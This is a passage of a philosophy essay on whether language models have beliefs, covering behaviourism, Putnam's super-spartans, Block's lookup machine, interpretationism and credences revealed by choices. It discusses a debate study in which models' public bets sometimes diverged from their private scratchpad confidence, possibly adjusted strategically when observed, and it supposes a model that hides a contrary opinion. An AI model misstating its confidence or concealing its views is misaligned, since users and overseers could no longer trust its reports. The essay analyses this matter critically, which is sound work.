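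Finally, Chomsky thinks that predicting what a complex organism "(or machine)" will do requires knowing about its internal structure as well as its surroundings. Skinner claimed that the speaker's own contribution was trivial. This is false of language models, since two models can give different answers to the same prompt. But that shows only that the causes of speech are partly internal, which Ryle could accept, and not that any of those causes is a belief.

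### The behaviourists' replies

Skinner never answered Chomsky's review. According to King, he thought Chomsky had misunderstood him too badly to be worth debating. Kenneth MacCorquodale replied on his behalf in 1970. Skinner's complaint has some merit. Chomsky spends several pages on evidence that animals learn without satisfying a drive such as hunger, even though he mentions in passing that Skinner rejects the drive theory of reinforcement. Chomsky would reply that Skinner's own notion of reinforcement is so elastic that no evidence could count against it.

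Behaviourists have also done the experiments that Chomsky thought were missing. King cites one count of 369 empirical studies of Skinner's verbal categories between 2004 and 2016, and another of 72 experiments on intraverbals alone between 2015 and 2020. These studies refute the claim that all the evidence comes from rats and pigeons, but they are a weaker reply to the objection about what the terms mean. An experimenter can teach a child to say "Paris" on cue without showing that the same process explains how the child later argues about French politics.

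Chomsky had objected that the probability of someone's uttering a given sentence is a meaningless notion. The most useful reply here came from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who also took a behaviourist view of language learning. He answered that he was concerned with the probability of her uttering it *in response to a query*, in an experiment. This solves the problem about the patient's head, because the doctor will certainly say yes if someone asks her whether he has one. Researchers usually study language models in the same way, by asking a question and looking at the probability of each answer. Quine's reply does not help with the model under instructions to say that the ice is thick, because the developer has fixed its answers to queries.

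Current writers have mostly revived a different part of the quarrel, about how much of language is innate. King reports that Steven Piantadosi thinks language models refute central claims of Chomsky's school, while Childers and colleagues reply that the models work only because of biases their designers build in. King is unconvinced by either argument, saying that Skinner and Quine always accepted some innate structure and that models are too unlike children to settle how children learn. A child hears about 10 million words or parts of words a year, while a model's training data contains around 300 billion by King's figure, and that number is rising.

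King seems right about this, but the dispute has little bearing on belief either way. A system could have internal states that deserve to be called beliefs even if it learned everything it says through reward, and a large innate grammar wouldn't guarantee that it had them.

### Reasoning text as covert speech

Skinner's theory also covers speech that other people cannot hear. In a passage that Chomsky quotes, Skinner describes thinking as behaviour that automatically affects the person doing it and is reinforcing for that reason. Chomsky remarks that cutting one's finger should then count as thinking. Skinner also describes speakers who examine a response before they release or reject it. On this view, someone who talks silently to herself is both speaker and listener, and her silent talk is still behaviour, though private.

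The reasoning that many language models write before they answer, often hidden from the user, closely resembles the silent speech Skinner had in mind. The model produces it by the same process as its answer, and each token is a response to the text before it. Researchers can also read this reasoning, which they can't do with a person's silent speech.

It seems best to treat reasoning text as behaviour that is private only from the user. One could argue that it is an internal state, because it sits in the context window, inside the instance if not inside the model, and can help to cause the answer. But behaviour can be a cause too. A skater who mutters "it will hold" may persuade himself to go out onto the ice, and the muttering is still something he does. A defender of revealed belief can therefore include reasoning text in the pattern, as one utterance among others.

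*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) compared such private text with the confidence that models stated. Ten models debated policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, a model bet from 0 to 100 according to how likely it thought it was to win, and explained the bet in a private scratchpad. When different models met, the average bet rose from 72.9 in the opening round to 83.3 in the last, and in 61.7 per cent of debates both sides finished above 75, which cannot be accurate for both. When copies of one model debated each other and were told their chances were exactly 50 per cent, their average bet still rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

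Prasad and Nguyen then asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether each bet matched the confidence in the scratchpad. The table gives the percentage of bets that Gemini judged too high or too low, with 60 debates in each condition.

| Condition | Mismatch, all bets | Mismatch where the scratchpad gave a number |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Copies of one model, private bets | 13.9% | 17.6% |
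| Copies told they had a 50% chance, private bets | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| Copies of one model, public bets | 13.8% | 20.4% |

In most mismatches the bet was higher than the confidence in the scratchpad, but when different models faced each other, bets above and below that confidence were about equally common overall. Prasad and Nguyen describe the finding as a gap between private reasoning and public confidence, and suspect that models adjust their bets strategically when the opponent can see them. The evidence for this is thin, because only one condition made the bets public, and its overall mismatch rate is almost identical to that of the same set-up with private bets. The public condition's rate is higher only among scratchpads that contained a number, and fewer than half of its scratchpads did.

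The bets are also an awkward measure of confidence. Under Prasad and Nguyen's instructions to the judge, a winning debater receives its own bet plus its opponent's, and a losing debater forfeits its bet. If this means that the winner gains the amount it staked, then at a credence of 0.7 in winning, each extra point staked earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, and the best bet is 100. If the winner only gets its stake back, a larger bet can only lose more, and the best bet is 0. Neither reading makes 70 the best bet. One model wrote that its opponent, being a copy of itself, would bet high, and that it should therefore bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". Prasad and Nguyen take this as a departure from the model's true confidence. It may be, but on the first reading the maximum is also a sound bet for any model whose credence in winning is above 0.5.

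Other cases look more like a real conflict. One model wrote in its scratchpad that the debate was "very close", then decided to bet somewhat more than 50 to show how confident it was. Skinner could treat the scratchpad and the bet as two responses with different consequences, without having to call either one the model's real opinion. If we are looking for an internal belief, the conflict shows that at least one of the two is a poor guide to it, but not which one.

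Prasad and Nguyen suggest that models' written reasoning may be justification after the fact. Their mismatch rates cannot establish this, because a model could invent a justification that matched its bet, or reason honestly and then bet differently for strategic reasons. A better test would be to change the scratchpad before the model bets, for example by replacing "very close" with "clearly winning", and see whether the bet changes.

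## Cases in which behaviour and belief seem to come apart

The debaters' scratchpads sometimes did not match their bets, but both were behaviour, and observing more behaviour might have explained the mismatch. Philosophers have invented cases in which observing more behaviour would not help. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations without thinking.

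### The super-spartans

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, attacks logical behaviourism, the doctrine that we can translate all talk about mental events into talk about actual and possible behaviour. He compares "pain" with the name of a disease. Doctors knew polio by its symptoms before they discovered the virus, and afterwards they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. Putnam thinks the meaning of the word had not changed, because "polio" had always meant whatever disease normally causes those symptoms. Similarly, he takes pain to be the usual cause of wincing and groaning, so it can occur without them.

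Putnam's "super-spartans" have trained themselves, for ideological reasons, to suppress every wince and scream, although they will mention an agonising pain in a pleasant voice. A behaviourist could point out that their children still cry, so Putnam supposes that, after millions of years, the children are born with the adults' convictions. His "super-super-spartans" don't even report pain, and pretend not to know what it is. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but nothing he says or does reveals this.

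The matching case for belief needs some care, because beliefs guide action. Someone who hides her belief that the ice is thin by skating across the middle may well drown. So suppose instead that a village priest decides at thirty that there is no God. He thinks his parishioners need their faith, so he preaches, prays and comforts the dying until his own death at eighty, and no bribe, drink or fever would ever make him tell. He behaves exactly like his devout colleague in the next parish. The argument against behaviourism is then:

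1. If believing something consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways, two people with the same behavioural dispositions have the same beliefs.
2. The priest and his colleague have the same behavioural dispositions.
3. The priest believes that there is no God, and his colleague believes that there is one.
4. So believing does not consist in being disposed to behave in certain ways.

A behaviourist can deny the second premise. If the priest stopped caring about his parishioners' faith, he would tell the truth, whereas his colleague would go on preaching. On Ryle's view, a disposition can go unused for a lifetime. This seems the best reply, but it explains the priest's belief partly by what he wants, which is the circularity that Chisholm and Geach objected to. Also, if the two men would act differently after the same change in what they want, something other than their behaviour must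 already differ.

The behaviourist might instead deny the third premise, arguing that nobody could ever check it. Putnam replies that we could examine the brain. He imagines that scientists detect waves coming from people's heads and find a simple scheme that decodes them into English sentences matching what ordinary people are silently thinking. If the same scheme turned the priest's waves into "there is no God", coincidence would be a very poor explanation. Putnam contrasts these waves with the electrical spike that accompanies pain in a human brain, which could have almost any cause. He allows that even the decoded waves might mislead, and imagines a further set of waves in which the super-super-spartans gloat about fooling the scientists with the first.

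A language model would resemble the priest if training had made it give one answer in every situation while it retained a contrary opinion. The probe in the kidney case might be evidence of such an opinion, but many things could make a classifier output "false", so the probe is more like Putnam's spike than his waves. A model's written reasoning is more like the waves because it is in coherent English, but it is also behaviour, so a thorough concealment would extend to it.

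Putnam imagines converting one of his super-spartans to our own way of thinking about pain. The convert starts to wince, and reports that his pains are no more intense than before. A developer could similarly train the model to be frank and then ask it about the patient again. But this training might give the model a new opinion instead of getting it to reveal an old one, and its report about which had happened would also be a product of the training.

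### Block's machine

The example of the priest is meant to show that someone can have a belief without the usual behaviour. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that something can have all the usual behaviour and no thoughts. He is writing about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever, but a thing that has no thoughts presumably has no beliefs either.

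Block starts by improving the behaviourist's definition of intelligence. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a judge could tell a machine's typed replies from a person's, but judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. He says "capacity" because a thinker who is paralysed, or who prefers to seem stupid, still has it and so is no counterexample to the definition.

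Block then describes a machine that meets it. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. For consistency, they might write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. If Aunt Bertha thinks the ice is thin, the machine will say so, warn skaters and turn down bets that the ice will hold. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers thought of everything it says, including any good puns.

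His argument has three premises:

1. If behaviourism is right, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it has thoughts.
2. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever people say to it.
3. The machine has no thoughts.
4. So behaviourism is wrong.

One objection to the second premise is that such a machine could never exist. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist is defining "intelligent". Another objection is that the machine runs out of lines after an hour. Block answers that people run out too, since nobody could converse for five hundred years. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the way it produces that behaviour, shows that it is unintelligent. If he is right, a behaviourist can agree with Block that the machine is unintelligent and still define intelligence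 by behaviour. But the obvious gaps in the machine's conversation are hard to use as evidence that it is unintelligent. For example, it can't discuss recent news, but neither could an intelligent person cut off from the world, like Robinson Crusoe.

A determined behaviourist could deny the third premise and say that the machine does think. Block answers with a story about Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other. When we learn this, we stop calling him a genius, so facts about how someone produces a performance can overturn our judgement of it. The story supports Block less than it seems to, because we could also have exposed Jones through more behaviour, by asking him to play one grandmaster alone. No such test would expose the machine within its hour.

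The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to change the first premise. According to Block, Dennett held that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, where each further step multiplies the work. This definition rules out the machine, but Block points out that it does so by placing a condition on internal processing. That seems right, so Dennett's amended definition is no longer purely behavioural.

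Block would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. He excludes only processing as crude as his machine's. His argument is strong against the view that behaviour is all we mean by "thinks", but much weaker against the view that behaviour is a good enough test for systems anybody could actually build.

### Whether a language model could be such a table

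Block's own figures show that a language model cannot be looking up its answers in a table like his, although some people suspect that it merely looks them up. He cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, so there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

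A smaller version of the machine stores one reply to each possible series of remarks by the other speaker. If that speaker makes 50 remarks in the hour, the machine still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies for the last turn alone.

A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at 16 bits each, can store 10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are 10¹⁵ possible opening remarks, so the model is about 60 times too small to store even one bit for each, let alone a reply. A model ten times larger would still be too small.

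The model must therefore use the same parameters to answer many different remarks, most of which were not in its training data. This distinguishes it from Block's machine, but does not show that it thinks. Block mentions a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with some of Weizenbaum's tricks, and might converse as well as most people do when bored or distracted. A model could similarly combine memorised answers about kidneys with more general methods.

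A subtler worry is that a model's intelligence may be borrowed. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on information without creating any. Models write new sentences, which seems to count against this view, but Lederman and Mahowald show how a new sentence could inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. So the fact that no programmer wrote the model's answer about the patient does not by itself make the opinion in it the model's own.

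### Narrow dispositionalism

In response to the two cases, some philosophers keep the view that belief is a matter of dispositions but specify the dispositions more carefully. Robert Stalnaker holds that believing the ice is thin means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if the ice were thin and your other beliefs were true. Ruth Barcan Marcus holds, roughly, that it means being disposed to act as if the ice were thin, given your desires, needs and circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) calls such views *narrow* because they leave out dispositions to have conscious experiences, though they can include dispositions to enter other mental states, such as drawing a conclusion.

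Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether existing AI systems have beliefs and desires, as part of a larger argument that things can go well or badly for these systems. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with files that record, in English, what the agent has observed and what it wants. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. One resident, whose description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, met all the other residents, invited them, and asked what they would like to do there.

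On Stalnaker's test, this agent wants a party and has beliefs about how to arrange one, because it acts in ways that would tend to bring about a party if its records were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think much simpler systems would also pass, including a program that learns from rewards and responds to changes in its surroundings in ways that promote its goal. Their verdict doesn't automatically apply to a bare language model, which they say cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself. We can apply Stalnaker's test to the kidney model only once we have said what the model wants.

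The priest's sermons serve his wish to comfort people if there is no God, and they would equally serve his colleague's wish to do God's will if there is one. The test allows either description, so it can distinguish the two men only by what they would do if their desires were different.

### Superficialism

In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel holds that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface. These are the behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions from his earlier account, while brain states and low-level architecture lie deeper. He compares belief to extraversion. Something in the brain no doubt makes a person outgoing, but anyone with the same tendencies would be just as extraverted, whatever was in her head.

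Schwitzgebel's main argument concerns why we ascribe beliefs. Whether your friend Trina thinks plaid dungarees are hideous matters to you because it affects what she will say about your boyfriend's clothes, what she will privately feel about them, and what you should buy for her birthday. Suppose another friend, Jordan, has all the same tendencies but a completely different inner architecture. If philosophers insisted that only Trina "believes" and that Jordan merely "schmelieves", we would want a third word for what the two friends have in common. Schwitzgebel expects the third word to be the useful one, and thinks "believe" had that meaning all along, or should have.

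One can reply with Putnam's example of polio. Patients cared about polio because of its symptoms, but reserving the word for illnesses with one particular cause was still worthwhile, because the cause affected how the illness spread and how to prevent it. Schwitzgebel could answer that how an illness spreads is also part of what it tends to do, whereas Trina and Jordan do not differ in anything they tend to do. He would probably be right that one word should cover two beings if we knew they matched so completely, but nobody knows this about a person and a language model. We have seen only a small sample of what the model does, and we may be able to learn from its architecture where it will stop behaving like a person.

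Schwitzgebel's test for belief includes experience, so a model without experience is at best an in-between case of a believer. For practical purposes he offers a substitute, *belief\**, which doesn't require experience. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when it is relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious consequences, and keeps doing these things unless it gets new evidence.

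In early 2025 he found that language models often failed this test. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes rated waffles above eggs and sometimes did the reverse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told him that the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table is iron, then listed the elements and concluded that it is cobalt. He thought models were stable enough for belief\* on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Those models are now old, so his examples are weak evidence about current ones, but anyone can put the same questions to a newer model.

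He expects robots to make it hard to avoid talking about belief. If someone secretly moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and it goes back to the old drawer, people will say that it thinks the pills are still there. Few will specify that they mean belief\* rather than belief. Block's machine would also have many beliefs\*, although Schwitzgebel would presumably deny that it was a full believer if it had no experience.

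### Interpretationism

The theories so far start with one belief and ask which dispositions go with it, whereas interpretationists start with everything a system says and does. They say the system has whichever whole set of beliefs and desires would make its behaviour most rational. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett's view that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Donald Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a person believes.

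In the kidney case, an interpreter would consider whether the model is 70 per cent sure but strongly averse to losing points, or doubtful but inclined to tell doctors what they expect to hear. She would prefer the description that made better sense of the model's other answers and choices. If both descriptions did this equally well, however much the model said and did, Davidson's view implies that there would be nothing further to find out.

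Critics worry that this is too generous, because we could also predict a thermometer by supposing that it believes the room is warm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Dennett's answer, that attributing beliefs to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test because we can explain it well by how its parts work. The Smallville agent does much better, since without the goal of a party, little would connect its long series of conversations with the neighbours.

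Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models. A model can invent a name for something new, which is a problem for the view that all its words get their reference from human texts. If the model has beliefs and intentions, it can refer to new things much as people do. An interpretationist can say that it has them without first finding something inside the model that corresponds to each belief. Lederman and Simon Goldstein have also defended an interpretationist approach to models. However, this approach makes it easy for a model to count as having beliefs, and a sceptic could accept that a model has beliefs in this sense while doubting that they are much like ours.

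Not all interpretationists restrict themselves to behaviour. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who works only from behaviour, with David Lewis's, who works from all the physical facts about a person. Lewis's interpreter could open Block's machine and take account of the list inside. She could also use a probe on the kidney model and weigh the result alongside the model's bets.

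### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Jerry Fodor, who requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and largely fit the ordinary generalisations about belief and desire, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. They also quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind now accept some form of representationalism.

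Fodor's account handles both thought experiments. The priest has a representation that there is no God, which drives his private reasoning even though his other wishes keep it out of his sermons. Block's machine contains the sentence "the ice is thin", and that sentence causes it to print something, but the sentence does not combine with other stored sentences to produce a warning to skaters. The programmers worked out that the warning goes with the sentence, and the machine only stores the result, so Fodor's third condition fails.

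The Smallville agents seem to pass the representationalist's test for belief. Their files contain English sentences, which can be true or false and which directly affect what the agents do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents really have a language of thought, which is English. This makes a good case that the agents believe what is in their files, but most of what such an agent relies on is not written there. For example, nobody had to record that parties need guests, because the underlying model supplied that. A representationalist has to look inside the model to decide whether the agent believes this too.

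Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have inner representations. They consider several theories of what makes a state represent something, including theories based on the information it carries or on how its structure mirrors the world, and argue that models satisfy key conditions of each. Their case relies partly on experiments that examine models' internal states. A representationalist would have to reconsider if those experiments turned out to be wrong, but Davidson would not.

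Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue for representationalism on scientific grounds. According to Schwitzgebel, they think a proper science of belief has to describe the architecture underneath our dispositions. He replies that this would give us a science of belief in humans, or perhaps mammals, and that it would be premature to deny that machines or aliens could have beliefs just because they are built differently. His reply works against anyone who insists on human architecture, but not against Fodor's three conditions, which a machine can meet, as the Smallville agents suggest.

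### Which notions of belief are revealed

The theories differ on the priest and Block's machine. The table shows the result of each theory's test in both cases, assuming the machine has no experiences.

| Theory | Does the priest believe there is no God? | Does Block's machine have beliefs? | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | Yes, if he would act differently with other desires | Yes, if we can credit it with desires | Revealed |
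| Schwitzgebel's superficialism | Yes, because of his private thoughts and feelings | In-between at best | Revealed, with experience added |
| Schwitzgebel's belief\* | Only if he would act differently with other desires | Yes | Revealed |
| Davidson's interpretationism | Nothing in his behaviour favours it | Yes | Revealed |
| Lewis's interpretationism | Yes, if the facts about his brain support it | Probably not | Internal facts count |
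| Representationalism | Yes | No | Internal |

Schwitzgebel's full account doesn't fit neatly under either revealed or internal belief. In his account, what the priest believes depends partly on feelings and silent thoughts, which are not revealed in the ordinary sense, but Schwitzgebel also denies that a belief is an inner state that causes behaviour. Dennett's views don't fit neatly either. His test for belief depends only on how well we can predict a system, but his amended test for intelligence also restricts how the system works. For Lewis, inner mechanisms can help to determine what someone believes, but each belief doesn't need its own inner sentence, as it does in Fodor's theory.

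## Credences worked out from choices

An interpreter of Davidson's kind, who works only from what a system says and does, might decide that the kidney model believes its patient is ill. To assign the model a credence of 0.7 rather than 0.8, she needs a way to turn behaviour into a number. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage each devised a way to work out credences from an agent's choices. A choice-revealed credence is one worked out in this way, from the bets an agent accepts or the decisions it makes.

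### Ramsey's method

Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), he imagines coming to a crossroads and taking the road he thinks is probably right. He sees someone across the fields who could tell him the way. The surer he is of his road, the shorter the distance he will walk to ask, so the farthest he would walk measures his confidence.

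Suppose the traveller values reaching the right place ten units more than reaching the wrong one, and would accept at most three units of inconvenience to walk over and ask for directions. If his credence that he is on the right road is *p*, he loses 10 × (1 − *p*) units on average by carrying on without asking. Three units is the most he would accept to avoid that loss, so 10 × (1 − *p*) = 3 and *p* = 0.7. An AI agent that can pay for a blood test before making a diagnosis faces the same kind of choice.

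The calculation takes the ten and the three for granted. Ramsey's real advance was to get numbers like these from choices as well:

1. Find a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Ramsey called such propositions "ethically neutral".
2. Offer her a holiday if the coin lands heads and a book if it lands tails, or the other way round. If she wants the holiday more than the book but doesn't mind which offer she gets, her credence in heads is 0.5. Otherwise she would want the holiday to go with the likelier side.
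3. Use the coin to measure how much she values other things. If she would as soon have a concert ticket for certain as toss the coin for the holiday or the book, the ticket's value to her is halfway between theirs. More tosses fill in the rest of the scale.
4. Offer her a certain prize, or else the holiday if the patient is ill and the book if he isn't. If the holiday is worth 10 on her scale, the book is worth 0, and she is indifferent when the certain prize is worth 7, her credence that he is ill is 0.7.

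Decision theorists call these values utilities. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the choice doesn't affect the resulting credence. The method assumes that she maximises expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by her credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, it also presupposes that her credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1, so it could not detect when they don't.

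### De Finetti's prices and the Dutch book

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a simpler measure in the 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays one euro if the patient is ill and nothing otherwise. The doctor's betting quotient is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, and if that price is 70 cents, her credence is 0.7. Ramsey had considered measuring belief by bets and thought the idea sound but inexact, because an extra euro matters less to someone who already has plenty and because some people like or dislike betting in itself. Small stakes reduce the first problem but not the second.

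Unlike Ramsey's method, de Finetti's can yield credences that break the rules of probability. Let A be the proposition that the patient is ill. Suppose the doctor would pay 60 cents for a ticket on A and 50 cents for a ticket on not-A, so that her credences are 0.6 and 0.5. A bookmaker sells her both tickets for 1.10 euros. Exactly one will pay out, so she gets one euro back and loses ten cents whether or not the patient is ill. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that someone who trades at her betting quotients can avoid Dutch books only if those quotients obey the rules of probability.

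The Dutch book argument works against a person's credences only if they commit her to betting at the matching prices. Suppose a doctor is 0.6 sure of A and 0.5 sure of not-A. Two tickets, one paying $1 if A is true and the other paying $1 if it is false, would cost her $1.10 at those prices and return only $1. If she remembers buying the first and refuses the second, she avoids that certain loss. If credences are just prices, her refusal means she no longer has both, but if they are mental states, she can refuse and still have both. A language model that gives the two figures in separate conversations cannot be made to lose ten cents either, but the figures still conflict, and a doctor who consults the model cannot rely on both.

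Another method is to pay someone according to how accurate her announced credence is. The payments have to be chosen carefully, because in the debates that Prasad and Nguyen staged, a debater who was 70 per cent sure of winning had no reason to bet 70. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) discusses the Brier score, under which a person who announces a credence of *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If her real credence is 0.7, she earns 0.79 on average by announcing 0.7, 0.78 by announcing 0.8 and only 0.70 by announcing 1. So if she wants only the highest average payment, her best choice is to announce her real credence.

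### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage worked out credences from choices without using money or ethically neutral propositions. He starts from states of the world, such as the patient being ill, and outcomes, such as winning two points. An act assigns an outcome to each state. For example, taking the doctor's bet is the act that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one point if he isn't.

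Savage then lays down axioms for a person's preferences between acts. She must be able to compare any two acts. Her preferences must be transitive, so if she prefers a first act to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. They must also obey the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, her choice between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy these and a few further axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. As Keeling and Street explain, the representation contains a unique set of credences, and its utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit.

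We can work out a person's credences from her choices between bets with the same prize. If she would rather bet that a patient is ill than that a coin will land heads, she thinks illness is more likely than heads. To get a number, we can compare illness with a lottery of 100 equally likely tickets. If she prefers a bet on illness to holding 69 of the tickets, but prefers holding 71 tickets to a bet on illness, her credence in illness is between 0.69 and 0.71. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, we can make these comparisons as fine as we like.

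People do not reliably obey the axioms. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The experimenters then removed a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options. This left a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 against a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and now most people preferred the chance of 2,500. By the sure-thing principle, removing the same part from both options should not have changed which one people preferred.

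The theorem assigns no credences to someone who breaks the axioms. If we use it to define credence, then no person or model can have incoherent credences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that it would then be pointless to tell people that their credences ought to obey the rules of probability. A researcher who tests whether a language model's credences are coherent must therefore mean something else by "credence", such as de Finetti's prices or a mental state.

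### One refusal, several credences

The kidney model gave a 70 per cent probability that the patient was ill but refused a bet that would win two points if he was and lose one if he wasn't. Suppose a bet wins *r* points or loses one, and a lost point counts *w* times as much as a point won. An agent with a credence of *p* that it will win should accept when *p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *w*, or equivalently when *p* > *w*/(*r* + *w*). At two points to one, the threshold is one third if losses and gains count equally, and one half if losses count double. If losses count double, the refusal fits a credence of 0.4 as well as one of 0.2.

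The point at which an agent switches to accepting this bet also depends on both its credence and its attitude to losses, so raising *r* until the model accepts doesn't reveal its credence on its own. The table shows three imaginary agents, each of which refuses at two points and starts to accept at three.

| Credence that the patient is ill | Weight of a lost point | Bets on illness if it can win more than | Bets on health if it can win more than |
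|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 4/3 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 16 1/3 |

As the last column shows, someone who offers bets on both sides can tell the three agents apart. A high credence makes an agent more willing to bet on one side and less willing to bet on the other, whereas a fear of losses makes it less willing to bet on either. Alternatively, before asking about kidneys, she could offer bets on a fair coin, as Ramsey would, to find out how heavily the agent weighs losses.

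Either way, the agent's choices determine its credence only if she also assumes something about its utilities. With the first method, she assumes that a point is worth as much to the agent when the patient is ill as when he is well, and with the second, that the agent treats bets on kidneys like bets on coins.

### Behaviourism and mentalism in decision theory

People who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about what a credence is. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourists as holding that credences and utilities are only a convenient way to redescribe behaviour. On this view, a credence is a kind of revealed belief, drawn from choices alone. Mentalists hold that credences and utilities are real states that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain the tracks in a cloud chamber, so they see a credence as an internal belief.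 Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, calls the mentalist view "realism", according to which credence is part of what causes preferences.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a strict behaviourism called "mindless economics". They hold that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that even if choices were the only evidence, a theory could still be about something else, just as an archaeologist can use pots and pans as evidence for a theory about how people lived. They also see no reason to rule out evidence from what people say or what happens in their brains, since other sciences have often found new ways to observe things.

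This is a good answer to Gul and Pesendorfer, but it does not show that credences exist. To show that, Dietrich and List rely on the principle that we should generally believe in whatever our best scientific theories require. Physicists, for example, had reason to believe in the Higgs boson before anyone detected it. The principle makes a reasonable case for mentalism about people. In their example, a man goes to Starbucks, and we have no better explanation than that he wants coffee and believes he can get it there. It is much less settled whether the best theory of a language model needs credences. Keeling and Street think it plausible that it does, but find the current evidence inconclusive.

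Mentalism also doesn't imply that we could read a credence off a brain scan. Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain, and they reject attempts to replace belief-based explanations with neuroscientific ones. A language model's credence might likewise be a real cause of its choices without being a number that a probe could find in its activations.

*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, denies that the two positions are sharply different. It argues that if we define mental states by what they do, hypotheses about them amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. Block's machine is a reason to doubt this. It could match a thinker's replies to every remark for an hour, although nothing inside it combines beliefs with one another or with desires. A functionalist can count this as a difference between what the machine's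 states do and what the thinker's do.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the right reading depends on what we use the theory for. He prefers mentalism for describing what people do, but argues that we need behaviourism to advise them on what they ought to do. Ramsey moved from treating credences as psychological quantities in his 1926 essay to treating them as part of a condition for acting consistently in his 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*. A hospital that only wants its model to order tests consistently could adopt this later reading. A researcher who wants to explain why the model refused the bet should, on Okasha's view, be a mentalist.

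### Different believers with the same preferences

In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving. But he would rather win $100 if she survives than if a coin lands heads, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Savage's method assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state, so it wrongly gives the man a credence above one half that she will survive. Utilities like his are called state-dependent, and Meacham and Weisberg point out that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent people who have them.

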